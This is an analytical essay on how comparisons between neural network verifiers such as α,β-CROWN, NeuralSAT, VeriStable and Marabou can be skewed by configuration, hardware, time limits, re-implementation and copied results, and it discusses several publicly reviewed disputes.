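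*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) avoids putting a competing tool at a disadvantage. Its verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then passes the unsolved instances to a mixed-integer solver that treats only a few important neurons exactly. For the comparison with α,β-CROWN alone, the paper uses the parameter files that α,β-CROWN's developers published for the same networks and changes only the time limit. The files specify, for instance, a batch size of 1,024 for one small MNIST network and 512 for a larger CIFAR-10 network.

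Liao and colleagues still tuned the new tool, Hybrid MILP, on the test networks, while the baseline kept the values its developers had chosen earlier. They chose by experiment how many neurons Hybrid MILP should treat exactly in each layer, with separate values for the fully connected and the convolutional networks. On four networks, they picked numbers that gave a running time similar to that of a competing configuration.

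### Components switched off

Khedr and colleagues turned off nnenum's adversarial search, which looks for counterexamples, and gave no reason. They did not turn off PeregriNN's own counterexample search, which samples random points from the input region and checks the network's output at each.

An experimenter who wants to compare only proof procedures can turn off counterexample search in every tool. Turning it off in only one tool makes the results harder to interpret. Without its search, nnenum can be slower only on false properties, so the effect depends on how many of the unsolved instances were false. nnenum solved 34 fewer instances than PeregriNN, but without a run of the full tool, readers can't tell how much of that gap came from disabling the search and how much from the algorithms.

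Liao and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN with and without its mixed-integer tightening of inner bounds, so the effect of that component is visible. They call the setup with tightening "Refined β-CROWN". The table gives the share of 100 images that each setup left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets. A name such as 5×100 means five layers of 100 neurons.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, unrefined, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
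|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST 8×100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 50% (1,002 s) | could not run | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 20% (373 s) | could not run | 11% (417 s) |

The paper's introduction reports that the undecided share falls from 20–58% to 8–15%, based on the unrefined column. On the four smallest networks, Hybrid MILP leads the unrefined setup by 37 to 46 percentage points, but the refined one by only 0 to 8. Refinement is also about ten times faster on these networks than running the unrefined tool for up to 2,000 seconds. The refined column is the better baseline for these four networks because the conference paper by Wang and colleagues also used refinement on them.

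Refinement was not an option on the two larger networks because, as Liao and colleagues explain, it is very slow and doesn't scale beyond about 2,000 ReLUs. The unrefined setup is therefore a fair comparison for those networks, and Hybrid MILP's leads of 40 and 9 points don't depend on a disabled component. The paper reports both setups, so readers can use the right column for each network.

A missing licence can also keep a component out of a comparison. Liao and colleagues note that GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes to the bounds, is slightly more accurate than α,β-CROWN on their networks. They didn't run it because it needed CPLEX, a commercial solver they had no access to.

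Disabling a feature in the baseline is good practice when it isolates the idea under test. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that require many related proofs about one network, such as finding the largest perturbation an image can tolerate. Its method records combinations of neuron states that branch and bound finds to be impossible. These combinations remain impossible when a later query covers a smaller region, so the verifier can skip them. The baseline was Marabou without this reuse. On 1,000 MNIST images, reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of completed tasks from 160 to 185.

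Since the rest of the verifier stayed the same, the difference measures the value of reuse in Marabou. It doesn't show that Marabou with reuse beats any other verifier, and Elsaleh and colleagues don't claim that it does. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* similarly compares α,β-CROWN with and without an added technique, which derives logical relations between neurons during the search. With the addition, the verifier proved more properties on all four benchmarks, and the extra probing took between 0.2% and 6% of the total time.

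Tuning can still enter a test of this kind, because a new component often brings a new option. *E-Globe* (2026) modifies the FSB branching rule by adding a second term to each neuron's score:

new score = FSB score + λ × (share of unstable neurons whose states match a predicted pattern).

With λ = 0 the rule is plain FSB, which makes it an ideal baseline. On one hard CIFAR-10 instance, the lower bound rose faster with the new term than without it, and λ = 0.1 worked best. Several values of λ gave an improvement, so it doesn't depend on a single value. The size of the gain at 0.1 is less certain, because the test used the same instance to compare the values and to show the benefit.

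The gain from a branching rule also depends on how the rest of the verifier is configured. A rule that reduces the number of splits can help a badly tuned verifier more than a well-tuned one, because looser bounds require more splits.

### Limits on threads and hardware

Khedr and colleagues ran every verifier in its own virtual machine with one processor core and 30 GB of memory. They ran at most four of these at once, on a host with 48 hyperthreaded cores, so that each had adequate access to the hardware. Running Marabou and Neurify with one thread fits this setup, since extra threads would only have competed for the same core.

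Every tool had the same resources, but limiting the number of cores slows a parallel tool more than a sequential one. Suppose a parallel verifier divides its work perfectly and needs 100 seconds on eight cores, while a sequential verifier needs 250 seconds on any number of cores. With a 300-second limit, both solve the instance on eight cores, the parallel verifier in less than half the time. On one core, the parallel verifier needs 800 seconds, so only the sequential verifier finishes within the limit.

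The machines developers choose give some idea of what their tools need. For VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues offered each team a choice of machines at equal cost. The nnenum team chose one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, while the α,β-CROWN team chose one with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor. A single core provides far less computing power than either machine. Limiting tools to one core is still sensible for comparing how much total computation each method needs, because extra cores can increase that total, as they did for MIPVerify.

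The lack of a graphics processor can matter even more for a tool like α,β-CROWN, which gets much of its speed from bounding hundreds of subproblems in parallel. The Oliva paper lists an eight-core processor and 16 GB of memory for its test machine, but no graphics processor. α,β-CROWN left 115 of the 173 instances on the base CIFAR-10 network unsolved after 1,000 seconds. On the two MNIST networks it solved 87 and 44 instances, while a simple branch-and-bound program that the experimenters built as a baseline solved 96 and 65.

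For comparison, when Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on the base network with a graphics processor, it timed out on 3% of the properties. The two tests also used different perturbation sizes and time limits, so we can't tell from the contrast how much the hardware hurt α,β-CROWN's results. The contrast is still a reason to doubt that the Oliva results reflect what the tool can do on the hardware its developers intended. For a user with only an ordinary processor, the Oliva comparison may be more useful.

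Liao and colleagues let each method use the hardware it was written for. α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU with more than 4,096 parallel threads, and the mixed-integer part of Hybrid MILP used 20 CPU threads. This avoids slowing either method with unsuitable hardware, but the running times partly reflect the relative power of the two devices.

A short time limit can similarly disadvantage a tool that starts slowly. On CNN-B-Adv, Liao and colleagues found that the verifier MN-BaB left 43% of images undecided after 30 seconds, compared with 22% for α,β-CROWN. After 2,000 seconds, the figures were 24% and 20%. Liao and colleagues suggest that 30 seconds was probably too short for MN-BaB on this network. Reporting only the 30-second results would have made the two tools look much further apart.

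### Re-implementations

Researchers sometimes re-implement a competing method because the original has no public code, or because they want both methods to share everything except the idea being tested. The re-implementation can be slower than the original or lack some of its refinements, but the paper still reports its results under the original's name.

The simple baseline in the Oliva paper re-implements branch and bound on top of ERAN, an older verification framework. It uses the same bounding method and the same rule for choosing neurons as Oliva, so the two programs differ mainly in the order in which they visit subproblems. Comparing them therefore tests the new idea much more directly than comparing Oliva with α,β-CROWN. The greedy version of Oliva was about 7 times faster than the baseline on average, with a median speed-up of 2.2.

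The weakness of the Oliva comparison is the order in which the baseline handles subproblems. The baseline takes them from a queue, first come, first served, and the paper presents this as the existing approach. *E-Globe*, however, describes the conventional rule as choosing the next subproblem by its lower bound, and attributes this practice to the β-CROWN paper. The conventional rule might therefore provide part of Oliva's speed-up over a plain queue. Testing a third program, with Oliva's bounds and the conventional order, would show whether it does.

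Liao and colleagues re-implemented selection rules rather than whole verifiers. Hybrid MILP needs a rule for choosing which neurons to treat exactly. In the same program, they compared their own scoring rule with one from an earlier paper by Chao Huang and colleagues and with an adaptation of FSB. On one CIFAR-10 image, the new rule needed 4 exact neurons to reach the accuracy that Huang's rule reached with 24. At another level of accuracy, the new rule needed 10 and the adapted FSB needed 22.

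This is a fair test of how well each rule selects neurons for Hybrid MILP, because the rest of the program is the same. But FSB's poor result is not evidence that it is a poor branching rule. FSB was designed for branch and bound, where it picks the next neuron to split and can choose again in every subproblem, whereas the version adapted for Hybrid MILP has to pick a whole group of neurons in advance.

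Researchers can check a re-implementation by first running it on a benchmark from the original paper. If its results fall well short of the published ones, its performance on new networks is not reliable evidence of how well the original method would do.

### Copied numbers

Researchers can copy a competitor's results from an earlier publication instead of running the tool themselves. Wang and colleagues did this for most of the baseline times in their conference paper. The figures for OVAL and ERAN come from the VNN-COMP 2020 report, and the other competitors' figures come from their own developers.

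Papers sometimes have a good reason to copy a competitor's published results instead of running the tool again. SDP-FO, a method based on semidefinite programming, took two to three hours per property on a graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that testing 200 images with ten labels each would take 5,400 hours, so they quoted the published results. Another competitor, OptC2V, had no public code for one of the networks.

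Copying a baseline's published figures helps the baseline, because its own developers usually chose the settings and nobody else can misconfigure it. However, those figures were obtained with the old version, machine and time limit. If the new tool ran on a faster machine, the ratio of running times is skewed in its favour. Percentages of properties proved depend less on the machine, but faster hardware can raise them too when many runs end at the time limit.

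The test images may also differ. Liao and colleagues couldn't run GCP-CROWN, so they copied its published results and warned that these came from a different set of images. After attacks, at most 65% of the images in the older set could still be proved robust, compared with 62% in theirs, so the older set was slightly easier. They therefore compared each tool's lead over a shared baseline. In the copied results, GCP-CROWN proved 2 percentage points more than β-CROWN. In their own experiment, Hybrid MILP proved 9 points more than α,β-CROWN, and they concluded that Hybrid MILP was significantly more accurate than GCP-CROWN. The conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that GCP-CROWN's lead would stay about the same with other images and a longer time limit.

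Researchers sometimes leave competing tools out of a comparison. Liao and colleagues left out PyRAT, the runner-up at VNN-COMP 2024, because it isn't open source and they couldn't run it. A claim to beat the state of the art then applies only to the tools the researchers could obtain.

Copied figures are also useful for checking a new run. Wang and colleagues tested refined β-CROWN on 1,000 images for each of the four smallest MNIST networks, and Liao and colleagues reran it on the first 100.

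| Network | Undecided, published by the developers | Undecided, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 14.3% | 13% |
| MNIST 5×200 | 12.7% | 9% |
| MNIST 8×100 | 20.0% | 21% |
| MNIST 8×200 | 17.6% | 16% |

The appendix by Liao and colleagues prints 13.7% for the second network, but the original figures give 12.7% (90.1% minus 77.4%). With only 100 images, chance can shift such a percentage by three or four points. The rerun therefore agrees with the published results, and there is no sign that the new setup put the refined baseline at a disadvantage on these networks.

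## Which comparisons have been publicly disputed?

Few disputes over verifier comparisons are on public record. The best-documented cases come from a VNN-COMP report and from reviews that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, publishes alongside accepted papers.

### Invalid counterexamples in an early comparison

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) set out to make the first experimental comparison of the verification methods published up to then. Their code repository, *PLNN verification*, includes the existing programs for two competing verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, with Planet linked directly to its official repository. They wrote two other methods themselves, one using a mixed-integer solver and the other using branch and bound. They also wrote scripts to convert problems into each tool's input format.

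If a conversion script changes the problem slightly, a tool with no bugs can return an answer that is wrong for the original problem. An experimenter can catch some of these errors by checking whether tools contradict each other and by running the network on every counterexample to see whether it violates the property.

In 2018 the group published an expanded version, retitled *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. It added their own new branch-and-bound verifier, BaB-SB, so they were now comparing competitors' tools with theirs. According to the paper's NeurIPS reviews, the main result was that BaB-SB succeeded on 98.40% of the ACAS Xu problems within an hour, while Reluplex succeeded on 79.26% within two hours.

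One reviewer objected to a different baseline, the mixed-integer encoding solved by Gurobi. Gurobi returned an invalid counterexample in about 12% of the cases in the CollisionDetection benchmark. The reviewer knew that such solvers make rounding errors but called a rate above 10% "unheard of" and suspected that the encoding was at fault.

The suspicion concerned strict inequalities. To refute f(x) > 0, a verifier needs an input with f(x) ≤ 0. A mixed-integer solver can't express "strictly less than", and it accepts small violations of its constraints. With a tolerance of 0.000001, it may return an input where f(x) is 0.0000005. Running the network on that input gives a positive output, so the counterexample fails. The reviewer suggested asking the solver for f(x) ≤ −0.001 instead. An error of 0.000001 would then be too small to make the output positive, but the solver would miss any true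 counterexample with a value between −0.001 and 0.

After the authors responded, the reviewer thanked them for the clarifications and asked them to move some explanations from the supplement into the paper. The published reviews don't show whether the encoding was at fault. The answer doesn't affect BaB-SB's lead over Reluplex, which is a separate program, but it matters for the Gurobi results, because the 12% may reflect a poor encoding rather than the ability of mixed-integer solvers.

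Another reviewer asked why the paper hadn't tested more existing branching rules, since BaB-SB's own rule contributed much of its speed. The solver SCIP already contained many rules that its developers had tuned and debugged. Without these, the experiments showed that the new rule was better than the alternatives tested, but not that researchers in verification needed a new one.

### The counterexample that α,β-CROWN didn't save

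Developers can also lose points because of how they configure their own tool. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe a disagreement between α,β-CROWN and CGDTest on a Collins Aerospace benchmark of networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. For one property, α,β-CROWN reported a violation and CGDTest reported that the property held.

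The competition's rules require the tool that reports a violation to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN hadn't saved one to disk, so the organisers treated its answer as incorrect and deducted 100 points. After the scoring, its developers produced a counterexample that proved the answer correct, but the penalty stayed in the published results.

α,β-CROWN had 60 other correct answers on this benchmark, worth 10 points each, and was fastest on 56 instances, worth 2 points each.

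| | Points | Share of the best score (727) |
|---|---|---|
| Published score, with the penalty | 612 | 84.2% |
| Without the penalty | 712 | 97.9% |
| With 10 points for the disputed instance as well | 722 | 99.3% |

The tool came third on the benchmark, behind nnenum with 727 points and MN-BaB with 715. Removing only the penalty would have left it third, while full credit would have moved it to second. It still won the competition overall.

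CGDTest received no penalty on this benchmark, even though its answer to the disputed property was wrong. Its developers describe it as a testing algorithm that uses gradient descent to search for inputs that meet constraints. As with a PGD attack, a failed search does not prove that no such input exists. Across the competition, the organisers counted 41 incorrect results from CGDTest, compared with five from VeraPak and one from Marabou.

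It is unclear from the report whether a wrong option value or a bug kept α,β-CROWN from saving the file. Either way, the search had worked, and the loss came from how the tool handled its output. An outside experimenter who knows the tool less well could easily make a similar mistake, and might then record a correct answer as a failure. In the competition, the developers could see the result and respond. Tool authors also helped prepare and review the report, which may be why it includes their explanation. The developers of a baseline in an ordinary paper usually have no chance to respond or review the paper before it is published.

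### A missing baseline for binarized networks

The fullest exchange concerns Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. In a binarized network, the weights and the neurons' outputs take only two values (or three for the weights, if some are zero). A neuron therefore just counts. It outputs y = 1 if at least b of its n inputs are on, after flipping those with negative weights, and y = 0 otherwise:

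y ↔ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ b).

This is a reified cardinality constraint. "Cardinality" refers to the count, and "reified" means that a variable, y, records whether the count reaches b.

A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂". Standard solvers don't accept the counting rule directly, so earlier verifiers translated it into clauses with many extra variables. Jia and Rinard instead built MiniSatCS, a modified version of the solver MiniSat that keeps a running count for each neuron. For example, if y is known to be 0 and b − 1 inputs are already on, MiniSatCS immediately switches off the remaining inputs.

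The submitted version of *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) compared MiniSatCS with Z3, a general-purpose solver, and with MiniSat using an older translation called sequential counters. In the NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer considered the paper unready for publication because important baselines were missing. More compact translations existed, such as cardinality networks. Researchers had also built pseudo-Boolean solvers, which work directly with sums of true-or-false variables, and some of these were extensions of MiniSat.

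In their reply, published by NeurIPS, Jia and Rinard said that those solvers handled ordinary cardinality constraints, not reified ones, and so could not solve the problem. They had used sequential counters because earlier work on binarized networks did. In a new experiment on three MNIST networks, MiniSatCS was 150.5, 55.3 and 90.2 times faster than the cardinality-network translation. They added that the paper proposing this translation for binarized networks had come out after the submission deadline.

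The experiment answered the objection about translations, but the argument about pseudo-Boolean solvers didn't hold up. The area chair, who weighs the reviews and the reply, explained in the NeurIPS meta-review that two ordinary inequalities can express a reified constraint. In the form that Jia and Rinard later used, they amount to

b·y ≤ x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ (b − 1) + (n − b + 1)·y.

For a neuron that needs two of its three inputs to be on, this gives 2y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 + 2y.

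| Inputs that are on | y allowed by the left inequality | y allowed by the right inequality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | y = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | y = 0 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 | y = 1 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 1 | y = 1 |

The two inequalities always force the right value of y and need no extra variables, so a pseudo-Boolean solver was a usable baseline from the start.

The reviewers still disagreed about which comparisons the paper needed. The critic wanted a comparison with any existing program that could verify binarized networks. Others thought it enough to compare with methods already applied to those networks. Both positions are defensible, but the two comparisons support different claims. The narrower one can show an advance in verifying binarized networks. To show that a new solver was necessary, the researchers also had to test existing solvers that nobody had yet used on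 these networks.

NeurIPS accepted the paper, and the area chair asked for the new results and more modest claims. The final version compares MiniSatCS with cardinality networks and with RoundingSat, a leading pseudo-Boolean solver, using the two inequalities. The section on the solver no longer describes it as the first extension to handle reified constraints. MiniSatCS was still several orders of magnitude faster than the other solvers on the test network. The reviewer was right that these baselines were missing, but adding them didn't change the ranking.

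Another reviewer asked whether the baseline solvers grouped variables from the same constraint when ordering them, and whether this simple change might give them much of the same benefit. The reply doesn't address this. Jia and Rinard also changed two settings in MiniSatCS because the changes made it faster on binarized networks. They made it guess randomly whether to try "true" or "false" first, and stopped it from reusing a variable's previous value. In describing the comparison, they don't say whether the MiniSat baselines had the same settings. König's largest average gain from tuning a solver was about tenfold, so settings alone seem unlikely to explain a gap of 55 to 150 times. But König tuned a different kind of solver, and running plain MiniSat with the two changes would have been a better test.

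Besides speed, the solvers differed in how easily their results could be checked. When a standard SAT solver finds no solution, it can write out a proof for a separate program to check. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the usual proof format doesn't support the constraints inside MiniSatCS, so its results can't be certified without further work. A user who needs a checkable proof might therefore choose one of the slower baselines.

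### Why so few objections become public

Many verifier papers appear at formal verification conferences such as CAV, which published Marabou in 2019 and PeregriNN in 2021. These conferences send reviews to the authors but don't publish them. If a conference publishes reviews only for accepted papers, an objection serious enough to get a paper rejected also stays private.

A published paper may also leave out an objection that changed it. Jia and Rinard's paper introduces the pseudo-Boolean encoding as "one potential alternative" to their method and doesn't mention that the comparison followed a dispute. Developers who notice that someone has misconfigured their tool can write to the experimenters privately, and a correction made before publication may have no public record.

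Reviewers don't always ask about configuration, either. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) describes the verifier later released as Neurify. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that this type of verification was important or could scale to large networks, but narrowly favoured acceptance because the tool was about ten times faster than earlier work. Another was inclined to accept the paper for its results, which mainly showed speed-ups of one to several orders of magnitude. The three reviewers asked about notation, the choice of perturbations, and an unexplained timeout in an experiment with one component removed, but none asked which versions of the competing tools the authors had run, or with which settings.

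## Is it enough to run a competitor with its authors' own configuration?

To reduce the risk of misconfiguring a competing tool, researchers can run it with its developers' settings. VNN-COMP makes this fairly easy because every team has to supply scripts that install its verifier and run it with the team's settings. Two papers from one research group, on the verifiers NeuralSAT and VeriStable, relied on these scripts, but both also used a new benchmark for which no competition script existed.

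### NeuralSAT against the competition entries

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduced NeuralSAT. Its search method comes from SMT solvers, which look for values that satisfy a mix of logical and arithmetic constraints. NeuralSAT uses a true-or-false variable to represent whether each ReLU neuron is on or off. It guesses the state of one neuron, works out the consequences, and uses bound propagation to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, it records a rule that excludes the combination of neuron states that made a counterexample impossible.

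Suppose NeuralSAT learns that neuron 1 can't be on while neuron 5 is off. Whenever it later guesses that neuron 5 is off, it immediately turns neuron 1 off and skips the cases where neuron 1 is on. It occasionally restarts the search with a different order of guesses but keeps the rules it has learned.

NeuralSAT takes its bounds from the same library as α,β-CROWN and picks neurons with the FSB rule, so a comparison between the two tools largely reflects how they organise the search and which options someone chose for each.

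Duong and colleagues chose competitors from the leading tools of VNN-COMP 2021 and 2022 and ran them with the 2022 scripts, which each tool's developers had tailored to each benchmark. Every tool ran on the same machine, with a 64-core processor and a 24 GB graphics card. The results are medians of three runs.

| Benchmark | Networks | Neurons per network | Instances | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
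| ACAS Xu | 45 | 300 | 186 | 900 s |
| MNISTFC | 3 | 500–1,500 | 90 | 900 s |
| CIFAR2020 | 3 | 17,000–62,000 | 203 | 900 s |
| RESNET_A/B | 2 | 11,000 | 144 | 900 s |
| CIFAR_GDVB | 42 | 9,000–49,000 | 60 | 1,800 s |

The first four benchmarks come from VNN-COMP 2022, where the time limits ranged from two minutes to more than twelve. Duong and colleagues tried several limits on their own machine and chose ones that let the tools score as well as they had in the competition. This check was sensible because a script written for one machine can perform badly on another.

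They made the fifth benchmark, CIFAR_GDVB, with a program that varies the architecture of a starting network. The table below gives the number of properties each tool proved, followed by the number it refuted. A dash means the tool didn't work on the benchmark.

| Tool | ACAS Xu | MNISTFC | CIFAR2020 | RESNET_A/B | CIFAR_GDVB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 / 46 | 56 / 22 | 148 / 42 | 49 / 23 | 60 / 0 | 452 / 133 |
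| NeuralSAT | 137 / 47 | 34 / 23 | 144 / 43 | 38 / 23 | 58 / 0 | 411 / 136 |
| MN-BaB | 105 / 47 | 36 / 10 | 145 / 36 | 34 / 23 | 47 / 0 | 367 / 116 |
| nnenum | 139 / 47 | 39 / 13 | 50 / 18 | – | – | 228 / 78 |
| Marabou, 2021 | 138 / 46 | 35 / 20 | – | – | – | 173 / 66 |
| Marabou, 2022 | 97 / 45 | 29 / 18 | – | – | – | 126 / 63 |

NeuralSAT came second, which is a good result for a prototype against tools that their own developers had configured. But the comparison left out VeriNet, a strong competitor that had finished second in 2021 and third in 2022, because Duong and colleagues couldn't get a licence for the commercial solver it needed. They replaced it with nnenum, which had finished fourth in 2022 and didn't work on two of the three benchmarks with large networks. NeuralSAT's second place therefore depends partly on which tools the group could run.

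### Two versions of Marabou

Duong and colleagues ran both the 2021 and 2022 versions of Marabou because they had noticed that the two performed differently. The 2022 version did worse, proving 97 properties on ACAS Xu and 29 on MNISTFC, compared with 138 and 35 for the 2021 version.

NeuralSAT proved 137 properties on ACAS Xu and 34 on MNISTFC. That was one fewer than the 2021 version of Marabou on each benchmark, but 40 more than the 2022 version on ACAS Xu and 5 more on MNISTFC. An experimenter who reasonably chose to always run the latest submission would have reported a clear win for NeuralSAT on both benchmarks.

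The cause of the decline is unclear. A competition entry includes code and the scripts that configure it, and either could have got worse between the two years. Running the 2022 code with the 2021 settings, if it still accepts them, would help show whether the code or the settings caused the decline. In any case, a configuration from a tool's developers isn't necessarily the best one they have published.

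### Does an untuned tool generalise better?

Duong and colleagues say they tuned no parameters for NeuralSAT, while α,β-CROWN's developers tuned ten on average for each benchmark. Duong and colleagues suggest that NeuralSAT's performance on large networks may therefore generalise better in practice, and that tuning could improve it further.

The second suggestion is plausible, but the first is harder to support because it concerns networks for which nobody has tuned α,β-CROWN. CIFAR_GDVB is the only benchmark in the study that could test it. The competition scripts didn't cover that benchmark, so α,β-CROWN must have run with its defaults, settings made for other networks, or settings the experimenters chose themselves. α,β-CROWN proved all 60 properties and NeuralSAT proved 58. If α,β-CROWN's lead on large networks came mainly from closely fitted settings, it should have lost that lead here.

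NeuralSAT came closer to α,β-CROWN on CIFAR_GDVB, where it proved 97% as many properties, than on CIFAR2020 and RESNET_A/B combined, where it proved 92% as many. But the way Duong and colleagues selected the CIFAR_GDVB problems could explain this. They ran α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB on the generated problems and removed every problem that these tools could solve within 20 seconds. This left hard problems that force a long search, as they intended, but it also removed the two competitors' quick successes while keeping any problem that only NeuralSAT could solve quickly.

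Suppose α,β-CROWN solves 40 of 100 generated problems within 20 seconds, and NeuralSAT, given the full time limit, solves 35 of those 40. Removing all 40 reduces α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT by five problems. Nobody can tell the size of this reduction from the 60 remaining problems.

Even an "untuned" tool may have tuned defaults, if its developers tried several values while building it and kept the best. In the experiments on CIFAR_GDVB, NeuralSAT restarted its search after 300 branches or 50 seconds, at most three times. It proved 58 properties with restarts and 38 without. Duong and colleagues don't explain how those thresholds were chosen. Still, NeuralSAT had no separate settings for each benchmark, which a user with a new network would value.

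The most useful missing experiment is a run of α,β-CROWN with one configuration on all five benchmarks. Without it, we can't tell how much of its lead of 41 proofs comes from tuning and how much from better algorithms. More than half of the lead, 22 proofs, comes from MNISTFC. Müller and colleagues list MNISTFC as the benchmark for which α,β-CROWN's 2022 entry needed Gurobi, and α,β-CROWN's developers say they use mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. So the developers' settings for MNISTFC probably added an extra method, rather than only adjusting numbers such as step sizes. A count of ten parameters doesn't distinguish an option like that from a slightly different batch size.

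NeuralSAT's developers still describe it as needing no tuning, and Ladner and colleagues report that it finished fourth at VNN-COMP 2026. This suggests that NeuralSAT is convenient to use, but we can't infer from it how α,β-CROWN would perform without its configuration files.

### VeriStable and a borrowed configuration

In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) extended NeuralSAT into VeriStable, which explores many branches in parallel and uses a mixed-integer solver to tighten the bounds of selected neurons. Some of these neurons turn out to be always on or always off in the current branch, so VeriStable doesn't need to split them.

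The group again made a new benchmark, MNIST_GDVB, this time from a fully connected MNIST network. They generated 38 networks and 16 properties, which gave 608 combinations, and removed every one that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds. This left 90 problems, and the comparison covers only the 51 that at least one tool solved.

α,β-CROWN's default configuration performed poorly on MNIST_GDVB. Duong and colleagues explain in a footnote that they therefore used the configuration its developers had made for MNISTFC, which gave good results. They didn't have to do this. The default was a defensible choice for an unfamiliar benchmark, and it would have made VeriStable's lead look larger.

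| Tool | Proved on the four VNN-COMP benchmarks | Proved on MNIST_GDVB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriStable | 392 | 48 | 440 |
| α,β-CROWN | 392 | 40 | 432 |
| NeuralSAT | 367 | 4 | 371 |
| MN-BaB | 320 | 20 | 340 |

VeriStable and α,β-CROWN proved the same number of properties on the benchmarks for which α,β-CROWN had its own developers' settings. VeriStable proved more only on the benchmark where α,β-CROWN ran with a borrowed configuration file.

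The borrowed file may not have suited MNIST_GDVB, whose networks have up to 5,100 neurons, compared with at most 1,500 in MNISTFC. Liao and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN's mixed-integer tightening doesn't scale beyond about 2,000 ReLUs. If the file switched this step on, the step may have used up much of the 900-second limit on the larger networks. A configuration made for MNIST_GDVB might have done better, and nine more proofs would have put α,β-CROWN ahead. It might also have solved some of the 39 problems that the comparison left out because no tool solved them.

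VeriStable had an advantage because Duong and colleagues tried it on MNIST_GDVB with several combinations of its new components before comparing it with other tools on the same problems.

| VeriStable's components | Proved, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Tightening only | 6 |
| Parallel search only | 14 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 |
| Parallel search and tightening | 38 |
| All three | 48 |

Based on these runs, VeriStable's developers recommended turning on every component, and they used that setup in the comparison. With restarts off, VeriStable would have finished two proofs behind α,β-CROWN instead of eight ahead. This is mild tuning, since turning everything on is the obvious thing to try, but α,β-CROWN's developers had no chance to make even that kind of choice for this benchmark.

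VeriStable used the same two values for its main numerical parameters on every benchmark. Duong and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can apply it to new benchmarks more easily. The results on the four VNN-COMP benchmarks support this fairly well, since VeriStable matched a tool with separate settings for each. On the unfamiliar MNIST_GDVB networks, however, NeuralSAT proved 4 properties without tuning, while α,β-CROWN proved 40 with settings made for a different benchmark. This doesn't refute the earlier suggestion about generalisation, which concerned much larger networks, but it shows that a tool that needs no tuning can still do badly on a new benchmark.

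The two papers also show how easily versions get mixed up. The VeriStable paper describes Marabou as a competitor in VNN-COMP 2022, but the figures in its single Marabou row are identical to those for the 2021 version in the NeuralSAT paper. On the same four benchmarks, NeuralSAT proved 14 more properties in the VeriStable paper than in the NeuralSAT paper, 8 of them on RESNET_A/B, while the figures for α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum stayed the same. Either NeuralSAT's code or its settings must have improved between the two papers.

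### The case for authors' configurations

A verifier's developers know which of its options matter and which combinations fail. The footnote in the VeriStable paper is evidence that this knowledge helps. Even a configuration that α,β-CROWN's developers had made for other MNIST networks worked better than the default, and experienced verifier builders chose to borrow it.

A published configuration file also makes an experiment easier to repeat, because another researcher can run the tool with the same file and compare the results. If the experimenters set the options by hand and describe them in a sentence, the reader has to guess any options the sentence leaves out.

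Using the developers' file also removes the suspicion that experimenters chose bad option values for a competitor, whether carelessly or deliberately. Experimenters have an interest in seeing their own tool win, and a reader can't easily tell carelessness from intent. Experimenters still choose the benchmarks, the version, the machine and the time limit, so readers can still question those choices.

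When a new tool with one fixed configuration matches a competitor that experts have tuned for the benchmark, the tuning can't explain the result, because any advantage from it went to the competitor. VeriStable's tie on the four VNN-COMP benchmarks is therefore more convincing evidence of its strength than its lead on MNIST_GDVB.

### Where authors' configurations fall short

A configuration file can be specific to a single network. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, CNN-A, the guide by Wang and colleagues lists four files, one for each of four differently trained networks. The files may not have been tuned separately, since each also has to specify which network to load. But someone verifying a fifth CNN-A network would have no file for it and would have to decide which of the four to copy.

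Settings such as batch size also depend on hardware, and even developers who avoid tuning may have to change them. According to Ladner and colleagues, David Shriver, who entered the new verifier Agate in VNN-COMP 2026, tuned only one thing for specific benchmarks: he reduced the batch size for large models.

Other values in a configuration suit a particular benchmark. Alberti's *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files* added the ACAS Xu file that CAISAR uses. This file makes neurons share their α values, which gives slightly looser bounds, according to a comment in the file. Looser bounds presumably matter little on ACAS Xu, where α,β-CROWN can split the inputs instead, but on an image network they could prevent it from proving some properties.

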